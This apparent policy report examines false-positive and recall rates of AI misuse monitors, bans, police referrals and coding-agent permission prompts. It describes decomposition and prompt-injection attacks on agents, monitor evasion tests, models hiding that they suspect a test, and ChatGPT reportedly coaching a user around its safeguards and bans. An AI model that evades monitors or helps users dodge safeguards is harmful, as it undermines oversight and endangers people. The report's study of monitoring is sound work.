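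Mild penalties limit the harm from mistakes. An undeserved evening at home is much less serious than an undeserved week in jail, which could make someone lose their job, so officers can reasonably impose a short curfew on weaker evidence. The Niskanen Center wants every new use of tagging to start with a pilot and, where possible, a randomised trial. A trial of swift penalties would need to count undeserved penalties as well as violations, because punishing people for every alert might also reduce violations.

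## Tests of AI misuse monitors

Tagging agencies often never learn which alerts deserved a response. Testers of AI misuse monitors can avoid this problem by running each monitor on sessions they have already labelled harmful or harmless and counting what it flags. The results depend heavily on which harmless sessions the test includes.

### Attacks on AI agents

Pramod and colleagues built a set of about 6,200 sessions in which an AI agent works for a user, covering two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into steps that look harmless on their own, such as finding a company's staff portal and then drafting an email from its IT department. In a prompt injection attack, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent obeys them.

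The decomposition tests have 582 harmful sessions and 583 harmless ones, plus 582 harder versions with unrelated requests inserted between the harmful steps. In the injection tests, the agent obeys the planted instructions in 1,881 sessions and ignores them in 947. The remaining 1,644 sessions test how monitors treat refusals.

Pramod and colleagues compared 17 monitors. Fourteen used general models with different instructions, and three used guard models, which developers train specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. The instructions greatly affected the results. One monitor rated the intention behind the whole conversation, while another read the same conversation but rated only the agent's latest action.

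| | Rates the whole conversation | Rates the latest action |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition: ranking score | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Decomposition: recall | 96% | 94% |
| Injection: ranking score | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Injection: recall | No usable threshold | 99.7% |

The ranking score is the measure described earlier for detectors of hijacked agents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recall given for each monitor is the highest it reached while flagging at most 10% of harmless sessions. On injection attacks, the monitor that rated whole conversations did little better than guessing, because the planted instructions appear in the conversation whether or not the agent obeys them. It gave 63% of the harmless sessions the top score of 10, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag at least 63% of harmless sessions.

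A 10% limit is high for a company that has to review the flags. Pramod and colleagues chose it because most of the monitors had a usable threshold at that limit. At 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack had none.

### Refused requests

Pramod and colleagues tested whether monitors respond to harmful actions or only to harmful talk by making a twin of each harmful decomposition session. The twin is identical until the step that would achieve the user's goal, which the agent refuses to take. At that step, the monitor that rates actions scored the harmful version higher in 561 of 582 pairs and scored both versions the same in the other 21. However, it still flagged 79% of the twins.

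The two results are compatible because the ranking compares single messages, whereas a flag depends on the highest score in the session. An agent might get a 9 for sending a phishing email and a 1 for refusing to pass on the stolen passwords. With a threshold of 8.2, the monitor flags the session despite the refusal. When Pramod and colleagues compared the highest scores from whole sessions instead, the ranking score was only 0.58.

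A threshold can also be wrong when the monitor ranks whole sessions well. Suppose harmful sessions score 9, refused ones 8 and ordinary ones 2. A company that has tested only ordinary sessions might set the threshold at 7 and flag every refused session. A threshold of 8.5 would flag only the harmful ones, but the company would have to test refused sessions to find that out.

Sometimes no threshold works well. When Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, acted as the monitor, it gave only whole-number scores. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless sessions, while a threshold of 10 flagged none but caught only 55% of the harmful ones.

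The 79% figure overstates the problem, because many of the agents had already done something harmful before they refused the last step, and Pramod and colleagues count flags on those earlier steps as valid. They also made twins in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step, and the same monitor flagged 47% of these. The monitor that rates whole conversations flagged about 95% of them and gave the refusals themselves an average score of 9.3. When an agent refuses because a series of tasks looks like fraud, the monitor seems to treat the refusal as further evidence of misuse.

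A realistic set of harmless sessions should include refusals because AI models often refuse harmful requests. If the imaginary provider with 100 million sessions a day had cut its false flags on ordinary sessions to 900 a day, half its flags would be correct. But if one session in 1,000 ended in a refusal and the monitor flagged 47% of those, it would add 47,000 false flags a day, and precision would fall from 50% to under 2%.

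Those extra flags would not prevent any harm, since the model had already refused. But they might help a company that reviews accounts, because someone who asks for malware and gets a refusal may try again in different words. Refusals therefore clearly count as harmless for a monitor that blocks actions, but less clearly for one that looks for dangerous users.

The test has other limits. One AI model wrote everything the agents did and simulated all their tools, and other models decided where the first harmful step was. Pramod and colleagues also had a model reword harmful sessions to escape detection. It succeeded in at most 5 of 40 cases, but it could not change what the agent did. They contrast this with SLEIGHT-Bench, a test in which the agent itself is the attacker. In that test, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6, with a false-positive rate of 1%, missed 20 of the 40 attacks in all ten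 attempts.

### A commercial filter in English and Ukrainian

*SITO* tests Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for harms such as romance scams, bullying and the recruitment of people to move stolen money. AI models wrote all 2,332 test cases, about half of which are harmful. Most of the harmless ones closely resemble harmful ones. They include genuine warnings from banks and copies of harmful messages with only the harmful parts removed.

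| Language | Cases | Recall | False-positive rate | Upper limit of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,410 | 88.6% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Ukrainian | 337 | 92.6% | 4.3% | 8.7% |
| Ukrainian, translated from English | 238 | 94.1% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Surzhyk (a Ukrainian–Russian mixture) | 95 | 97.9% | 0% | 7.6% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and Russian | 84 | 95.2% | 0% | 8.4% |
| Switching between Ukrainian and English | 85 | 100% | 2.3% | 12.1% |
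| Ukrainian in Latin letters | 83 | 97.6% | 0% | 8.6% |

The last column gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The service flagged no harmless messages in Surzhyk, but with so few cases its real false-positive rate could be above 7%. The higher rate for original Ukrainian comes from seven false flags, all on edited copies of harmful messages, so the edits may have caused them rather than the language.

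Recall varied more with who was speaking. The service flagged 95% of messages from people doing harm, but only 64% of reports from bystanders. It caught 68% of the harmful cases written by an AI model that produced a small part of the test, compared with 94% and 90% for the two models that wrote the rest. The first model wrote only 28 harmful cases, but the gap suggests that the service might do worse on messages written by real people. When the researcher sent every case three times, 3.2% of cases got inconsistent decisions.

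The vendor provided free access to the service and engaged the company that commissioned and funded the study, but it saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors.

### Precision on a balanced test set

When half the cases in a test are harmful, there are relatively few harmless ones for a monitor to flag by mistake. In the English test for social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), Tuteliq Detect caught 92.5% of harmful cases and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones, so about 96% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, 18% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful, and 0.02% if one in 100,000 were.

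*SITO* also calculates cautious figures, which combine the lowest plausible recall with the highest plausible false-positive rate.

| Category (English) | Harmless cases flagged | Precision in the test | If 10% are harmful | If 5% are harmful | If 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 4.3% | 96% | 50% | 32% | 8% |
| Bullying | 1.7% | 98% | 60% | 41% | 12% |
| Payment fraud | 0% | 100% | 73% | 56% | 20% |

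The service made no false flags for payment fraud, but the test had fewer than 120 harmless cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful, four in five flags would be wrong. The harmless test cases are harder to classify than most ordinary messages, so precision might be better in practice, except on platforms where people mostly discuss money or dating.

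In the gambling category, the service's risk scores separated harmful from harmless cases perfectly, but the service recommended no action on 14% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold would have caught more harmful cases without adding false flags, so this is the opposite of the mistake with refused requests.

### BELLS and its easy harmless examples

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) introduced BELLS, a test of monitors. They compared five specialised products with six general models, which they simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The test had 990 plain prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful ones, and more than 5,000 versions that used a jailbreak, such as hiding the request in a story or in code.

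All six general models scored higher overall than all five products. The best, GPT-4, caught about 87% of harmful prompts, with or without a jailbreak, and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because the researchers also used it to help label the prompts. One product, LLM Guard, missed every plain harmful prompt in nine of eleven categories. The tests date from early 2025, so the rankings of particular models are outdated.

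The BELLS score is the average of a monitor's recall and the share of harmless prompts it doesn't flag. A monitor that never flags anything therefore scores 0.5, and lowering an already low false-positive rate barely raises the score. GPT-4 scored 0.926 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Cutting that rate to one in 100,000 would raise its score only to 0.933. But if one prompt in 100,000 were misuse, the same cut would raise its precision from 0.06% to 46%.

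One reader commented on *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about the study, that the study's harmless examples were too easy, such as questions about what to do after a snake bite and whether the model had heard of the word "schadenfreude". The reader suspected that general models often classify innocent requests as harmful for far-fetched reasons, which such examples could not reveal, and recommended a test designed to measure this. The reader also pointed out that blocking would annoy users even at 99% accuracy, and that checking every query with a second model is expensive.

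The researchers replied only about the cost, estimating that using a smaller model to monitor a larger one would add about 10% to computing costs, though they had not tested this setup. Mariaccia and colleagues argue in their paper that when the stakes are high, missing harmful content is worse than an occasional false alarm. The reader agreed that safety-critical uses need strong monitoring, but did not think most chatbot use was in that category.

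The objection to the examples seems right. BELLS contains harder prompts, such as a request for a free copy of Photoshop, but leaves them out of the overall score because people disagree about whether a monitor should flag them. It also leaves out harmless requests inside jailbreaks, so a product could flag all of these and still have a false-positive rate of zero. According to the forum post, most of the specialised products flagged every question in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

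A second reader did not mind such mistakes, arguing that harmless users don't use jailbreaks. The researchers answered that fiction writers may use elaborate prompts for innocent reasons. The reader wanted to know how many very harmful questions a monitor catches at a very low false-positive rate on real traffic, counting only questions the model would answer. That measure would be more useful to an AI company than the BELLS score, and it would not credit a monitor for flagging requests that the model refuses anyway.

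A more recent test casts doubt on the idea that general models make better monitors. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe for their company's model and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions. The probe caught 93% of harmful passages, while a monitor using the general model Kimi K3 caught 73%. However, the company was testing its own product, and an AI model labelled the passages. Passages got no label when the labelling process gave no clear answer, which probably made the test easier.

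### Harder harmless examples

A monitor's false-positive rate can vary widely between types of harmless prompt. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tests a monitor called HERALD on seven sets of harmless prompts. HERALD flagged less than 1.5% of prompts on average, and none of the maths or code prompts. But on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, it flagged between 3% and 6%, depending on which model it was monitoring. The average would be misleadingly low for a chatbot whose users mostly ask for everyday help.

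Some tests use harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its monitor wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe prompts in one such test, XSTest, and concludes that the monitor does not tend to over-block. That is 12 of only 250 safe prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts could be from about 3% to 8%. Even 3% would be a nuisance for programmers who often write this way.

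General models make this kind of mistake too, as the first critic of BELLS suspected. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example of someone who wrote that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. Two small general models flagged the message as harmful, and a third did not.

Error rates considered low in research can still be far too high for a large service. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models and describes PolyGuard-8B's error rates on prompts as low. The model missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At that false-positive rate, a provider with 100 million harmless sessions a day would get about nine million false flags daily, though ordinary sessions are probably easier to classify than the test prompts.

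Developers can also train monitors on difficult harmless examples. For every type of harmful prompt, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) creates a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary, changing only the intent or framing. Such counterparts are hard to write well. In *SITO*, a first check found that 38 of 71 supposedly harmless copies written by one AI model still contained the harmful element, and the researcher had to replace them.

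### Disputed labels and referrals

Wrong labels in a test can distort a monitor's measured false-positive rate. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its monitor's apparent mistakes were prompts that arguably deserved a flag, including some about covert poisoning that the test had labelled safe. If one in 1,000 examples labelled safe were actually harmful, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is 100 times the 0.001% a company might be trying to demonstrate.

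Some monitors can refer a case to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows how much a monitor's measured recall and false-positive rate can depend on whether researchers count referrals as flags. The system in the study had 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 11.7% when referrals counted. When they didn't, the same run had 0.8% recall and a false-positive rate of 1.5%, because the system blocked hardly anything itself.

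It referred 68.5% of the test traffic, which the study considers too much for most uses. But the two sets of figures imply that about 70% of the test cases were attacks. If attacks were rare, the system would refer about 10% of traffic. A provider with 100 million sessions a day would still send about ten million cases a day to human reviewers.

### How many harmless sessions a test needs

To show with 95% confidence that its monitor wrongly flags no more than one harmless session in 100,000, a company needs to run the monitor on about 300,000 harmless sessions with no false flags. If the true rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* harmless sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

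| Harmless sessions, none flagged | 95% upper bound | False flags a day at that rate, from 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | 0.9% | 910,000 |
| 525 | 0.6% | 570,000 |
| 1,153 | 0.3% | 260,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

Mariaccia and colleagues used 330 harmless prompts, Pramod and colleagues used 525 sessions to measure false positives for decomposition attacks, and *SITO* has 1,153 harmless cases in total across all languages. Tests of this size can show that a monitor is poor, but not that a good one is ready for a very large service.

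Even 300,000 sessions may not be enough to show that a monitor's false-flag rate is below one in 100,000. A monitor with a true rate of one in 100,000 would average three false flags in that test and have only a 5% chance of making none. A monitor with a tenth of that rate would have a 74% chance of making none. If the test produced one false flag, the company would need about 474,000 sessions in total to support the same claim.

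The sessions must also be varied and resemble live traffic. A researcher could produce 300,000 cases by writing 300 versions of each of 1,000 prompts, but a monitor that handled one version correctly would probably handle the others correctly too. The effective sample would then be much closer to 1,000.

An AI company can test a misuse monitor by running it on a random sample of its own traffic and reading only the flagged sessions. This avoids most of the work of labelling every session by hand, which would take 10,000 hours for 300,000 sessions at two minutes each. If one session in 100,000 is misuse, a sample of that size contains about three cases, so the company can treat the unflagged sessions as harmless with little error. Outside researchers usually have no access to this traffic and have to rely on the rates that companies publish.

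To measure recall, the company also needs sessions it knows are harmful, such as attacks by hired testers. About 100 such sessions would be enough to estimate a recall of 90% to within six percentage points, but only for attacks like those the testers tried.

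## What AI companies report about flags, reviews and bans

Anthropic has published some of these rates for its live services. The most precise is for the classifiers that stop its model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the company ran a new version on real queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", meaning its decisions were not carried out. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the new version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000.

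### What a flag rate reveals

The 0.05% is a share of all queries, harmful and harmless together, so it is not one of the four measures of a monitor. But it is related to three of them:

flag rate = (base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

The classifiers flag at most about one query in 2,000, so their false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, and the misuse they catch makes up no more than one query in 2,000. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, could still be anything from zero to 100%.

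The imaginary provider with 100 million sessions a day would get 50,000 flags a day at a flag rate of 0.05%, counting each session as one query. If recall were 90%, precision would depend on how common misuse is.

| Share of sessions that are misuse | Correct flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 9,000 | 18% |
| One in 100,000 | 900 | 1.8% |
| One in a million | 90 | 0.18% |

Anthropic could estimate precision by having experts read a sample of the flagged queries. It could not estimate recall by sampling unflagged sessions, because only about one in a million of them is a missed case in the middle row of the table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* relies instead on attacks by hired testers, which show how hard the system is to beat but not what share of real misuse gets through.

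Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines automatic detection with user reports. On a public forum, a company could roughly estimate recall by checking how many of the posts that users reported had already been flagged by its software. But a conversation with a chatbot is usually private, so nobody else is there to report it.

### Refusals and computing costs

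*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its 0.05% with 0.38% for the first version of the classifiers. The earlier figure is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues (2025) measured in *Constitutional Classifiers* on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true figure could easily be from 0.2% to 0.6%. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, so 0.38% is an estimate of the false-positive rate.

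The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. When the researchers measured an older design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073% of queries. The difference may be partly because Sharma and colleagues sampled whole conversations. If conversations contain five queries each, and each query has an independent 0.073% chance of refusal, about 0.36% of conversations will include a refusal.

| Design | Added computing, relative to the older design | Live queries refused |
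|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on the question and the answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier (the final system) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses by far the least compute, but it refuses slightly more queries than two of the others. Anthropic says the first classifiers increased compute use by 23.7%. If the older design in the table added about as much, the final system would add about 0.8%.

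Most of the saving comes from the probe, which uses activity that Claude has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system combines their scores. Fewer than one in 100 of these queries are refused. The probe's scores are more independent of the classifier's than those of two ordinary classifiers are of each other. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less strongly with the larger classifier's scores than another classifier's scores did.

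An average over all traffic does not show who receives the refusals. Most users may never see one, while a virologist could see several a week. The researchers found that the probe, used on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the ordinary classifiers did.

### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google DeepMind has put probes into public versions of its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The error rates in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* come from test sets rather than live traffic. The probe the researchers selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain a past data breach. It caught 91% of short attack prompts, but only 58% of those that another model had rewritten as stories.

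The researchers chose the threshold by treating one percentage point of wrong flags on ordinary prompts as ten times as bad as one percentage point of missed attacks. This still treats a single missed attack as much worse than a single wrong flag, because attacks are so rare that one percentage point of ordinary prompts is far more cases than one percentage point of attacks. A missed attack counts as about 10,000 times as bad as a wrong flag if one prompt in 100,000 is an attack, but only about 100 times as bad if one in 1,000 is. A company that sets its threshold this way is therefore relying on a base rate of attacks, whether or not it states one.

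The researchers also gave mistakes on harmless security questions only one twenty-fifth the weight of mistakes on ordinary prompts, because they considered occasional mistakes of that kind acceptable. This makes sense for the service as a whole, since attack prompts closely resemble defensive work, but it means that people who defend computer systems for a living will get more than their share of wrong flags.

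### Putting a model's internal activity into words

The probes produce only a score. Anthropic's interpretability team has also built tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe a piece of activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so.

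According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the interpretability team now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey stated on 3 December that it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This work concerns misbehaviour by the model itself, such as covering up a forbidden action, not misuse by users.

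Monitors that rely on descriptions in words call for some caution, partly because the training method rewards descriptions that help to reconstruct the model's internal activity, which does not guarantee that they are true. An unreliable monitor could still be a useful extra check, because it has information missing from the written conversation. Using one to look for dangerous users would also raise a privacy problem, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model has inferred it from context.

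### 11.4 million banned accounts

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This was nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table also uses Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) for 2024. For appeals in late 2025, it uses *Public Data. Public Sources* from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

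| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals, so the total had been fairly low before it jumped.

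The number of bans does not measure how much misuse there is, because Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service, and one spammer may open thousands of accounts. To work out the base rate, an outsider would need to know how many bans were for serious misuse, how many accounts there were in total and how much misuse the monitors missed. Anthropic's page gives none of these figures. It also leaves out the number of flags, so an outsider cannot work out how often a flag leads to a ban.

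The page does not explain the increase either. Claude may have attracted more users or more spammers, or Anthropic may have improved its detection or enforced its regional rules more strictly. The total is about 63,000 bans a day. If a person spent two minutes on each, Anthropic would need about 260 people working eight-hour shifts every day, so it probably automates many of the decisions.

### What reversed bans say about precision

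If every reversal in the first half of 2026 corrected a mistake, at least 42,000 bans were wrong, and at most 99.6% were right. That is an upper limit on the precision of bans, but the figures give no lower limit, because some people never appeal and reviewers may reject appeals that deserve to succeed. The number of wrong bans is:

reversals ÷ (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

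Anthropic's figures are compatible with both 105,000 wrong bans (0.9% of the total) and 1.68 million (15%). The total would be 105,000 if half of wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, and 1.68 million if only 5% appealed and half of those appeals succeeded.

The 10.6% success rate also can't be applied to all bans, because people who appeal are different from people who don't. A programmer who pays for Claude and uses it every day has a strong reason to appeal, while someone with a free account may just open another. A spammer who loses 1,000 accounts has little reason to appeal any of the bans.

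The success rate of appeals to Anthropic tripled between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, but its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or worked through appeals from an earlier period. As with tag alerts, a careful review of a random sample would be a much better measure of mistakes.

Appeals also reveal only the mistakes that users notice, and someone who gets a weaker answer without being told doesn't know there is anything to appeal. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic promised to tell users when its AI rejected or downgraded a request because of national security concerns, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*.

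### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A company that finds a dangerous user has to decide whether to tell anyone. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged conversations about gun violence between ChatGPT and Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, Canada, but did not alert the police. Police say that on 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and then killed herself. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) gives this account, summarising a report in the Guardian.

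OpenAI also seems to have banned at least one of her accounts, and she seems to have kept using ChatGPT afterwards. ChatGPT reportedly gave her tips on how to avoid another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026). Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that an American journalist obtained some of the conversations and found that the chatbot had taught her how to get around its safeguards.

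Lawsuits differ on who decided not to call the police. Some allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to do so. OpenAI denies the claims (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia's lawsuit, filed on 21 September 2026, alleges that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders overruled the safety staff. Bot Mutiny reports that this claim relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

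Whichever account is correct, OpenAI had detected the case more than seven months before the attack, so a monitor with higher recall would have made no difference in June 2025. If the lawsuits' claims are true, the reviewers also recognised the danger, and a clearer rule about who makes the final decision might have mattered more than a better classifier. Similarly, in Evan Ebel's case in Colorado, the tag sent an alert but officials responded too slowly.

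The ban created a second detection problem, because someone who opens a new account starts without any flags. Unless the company can link the two accounts, reviewers may mistake the person's tenth worrying conversation for the first, and the company can end up knowing less about a dangerous person than it did before the ban.

Like the tagging cases, this one became public because of a crime. To judge the decision fairly, an outsider would need to know how many other users OpenAI had flagged for similar conversations and how many of them never hurt anyone. What the police could have done is also uncertain. They might have found weapons or a plan, or they might have closed the case after speaking to a teenager who denied everything.

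### How many people to report

Suppose a company's reviewers find 10,000 users a year whose conversations about violence worry them, and ten of those users later attack someone. Suppose also that a police inquiry into a future attacker would prevent the attack one time in five. The company could report all 10,000 users, or only the 500 most alarming, who include six of the ten attackers.

| | Report the top 500 | Report all 10,000 |
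|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 6 | 10 |
| Other people reported | 494 | 9,990 |
| Police time, at two hours each | 1,000 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Attacks prevented a year, on average | 1.2 | 2 |

Going from the first policy to the second would prevent 0.8 more attacks a year but produce 9,500 more reports, or about 11,900 for each additional attack prevented. The police could spare the time, since 20,000 hours is the work of about 11 full-time officers. The harm to the 9,990 other people is harder to weigh. It might be small if the police only checked their records. It could be severe if armed officers came to each door, and people might be hurt during some of those visits.

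The result also depends on how well reviewers can rank people. If they could not tell who was most dangerous, the top 500 would include only one future attacker every two years, and there would be no good reason to stop at 500.

### Arguments for a lower threshold

A report to police can be worthwhile even when the company considers an attack unlikely, because police may have information that the company lacks. A conversation about shooting people could come from a novelist or from someone with a gun and a history of threats, and a police database may help to tell them apart. Giving a second AI reviewer different information from the first has the same advantage.

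A ban does not stop someone from using another company's model. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, gives this as a reason for a central reporting system that would alert other developers. He is mainly concerned with biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. A banned user may not even need to change companies, since Van Rootselaar apparently returned to ChatGPT after being banned.

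Companies also have a conflict of interest. Reporting a user can bring bad publicity and, as the lawsuits against OpenAI allege, staff who recommend a report may have to persuade executives who worry about the firm's reputation. A legal duty to report would leave executives less room to refuse. It could keep the threshold high, and so cover no more people, but require a report whenever a case meets it.

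American law permits companies to report emergencies but does not clearly require them to, as de Mello Barreto explains. A provider can disclose a user's messages if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. This covers a person who says they are loading a gun more clearly than one who might attack in seven months. Companies can also rely on users' consent to their privacy policies, though critics often question whether that consent is legally sufficient.

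### Arguments against a lower threshold

People tell chatbots things they would not put in an email. De Mello Barreto argues that conversations with AI can expose intimate thoughts and relationships, and that American courts may therefore give them more protection than bank records. If users expected the police to read their worst thoughts, some people frightened by their own violent urges might stop talking about them. A lower threshold could then reduce the number of dangerous people a monitor can find.

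Another objection is that a duty to report can give companies a reason not to look. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but does not make them search for it. De Mello Barreto points out that Meta reports such material on public Facebook feeds but cannot detect it in encrypted WhatsApp messages. An AI company could similarly move its models onto users' devices, where it would no longer see the conversations. Requiring companies to search might prevent this, but it would raise a constitutional problem, because a search that the government orders is no longer purely private.

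The child-protection rules are also easier to apply than a rule about violence would be. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. About 84% were for files that matched a list of known images, and 13% came from a classifier that looks for new ones. No equivalent list exists for people about to commit a shooting, so nearly every report about them would depend on someone's judgement.

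De Mello Barreto suggests that software look only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, that companies delete the data after a fixed period, and that the police be barred from using it for lesser offences. These safeguards would protect most users, but they would probably have excluded the Tumbler Ridge conversations, because a school shooting is not among the catastrophes he has in mind. A rule that covered shootings would have to include far more conversations, and less clearly defined ones.

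He also considers a milder requirement, under which companies would keep records of high-risk use but the government would need legal process to see them. This would help the police when they already suspected someone, without sending them thousands of reports about harmless people. But in Tumbler Ridge it would have helped only if the police had already had a reason to ask for the records.

### OpenAI's policy since the shooting

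OpenAI has committed to notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others, and "imminent" is a high threshold. A reviewer who took Van Rootselaar's conversations seriously in June 2025 might still have decided that they did not meet it, because the attack was months away. A test based on how serious and specific a threat is, without requiring that it be imminent, would cover more cases like this one, but also more people who would never act.

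Altman has apologised publicly, but British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province wants damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If the province succeeds, a judge may have to decide how much danger a company must see before it calls the police.

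## Permission prompts and access checks for AI users

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Traditionally, they ask the user before doing anything that could cause damage. The user's role is like that of an officer who decides whether a tagged person may go out. But while some California counties want a week's notice of a change to a tagged person's plans, an agent's requests are meant to be answered within seconds, and there may be hundreds in one session.

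### How often users approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of requests. Users with a 97% approval rate would refuse 30 requests in 1,000, at most one of them dangerous.

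Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic was also about to make the automatic approver the default. Low stakes do not explain why the testers got worse as sessions went on, but the decline may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click through quickly would get there more often. The results suggest that adding a human check after the automatic one would help little. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the approver missed,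 which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% approved them by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

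Many users turn permission prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examines about agents and files. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the file contains.

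### Automatic approvers

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator chose another default. In this mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A classifier checks most other actions. It makes a quick decision on each one and reasons at more length only about those it first marks for blocking.

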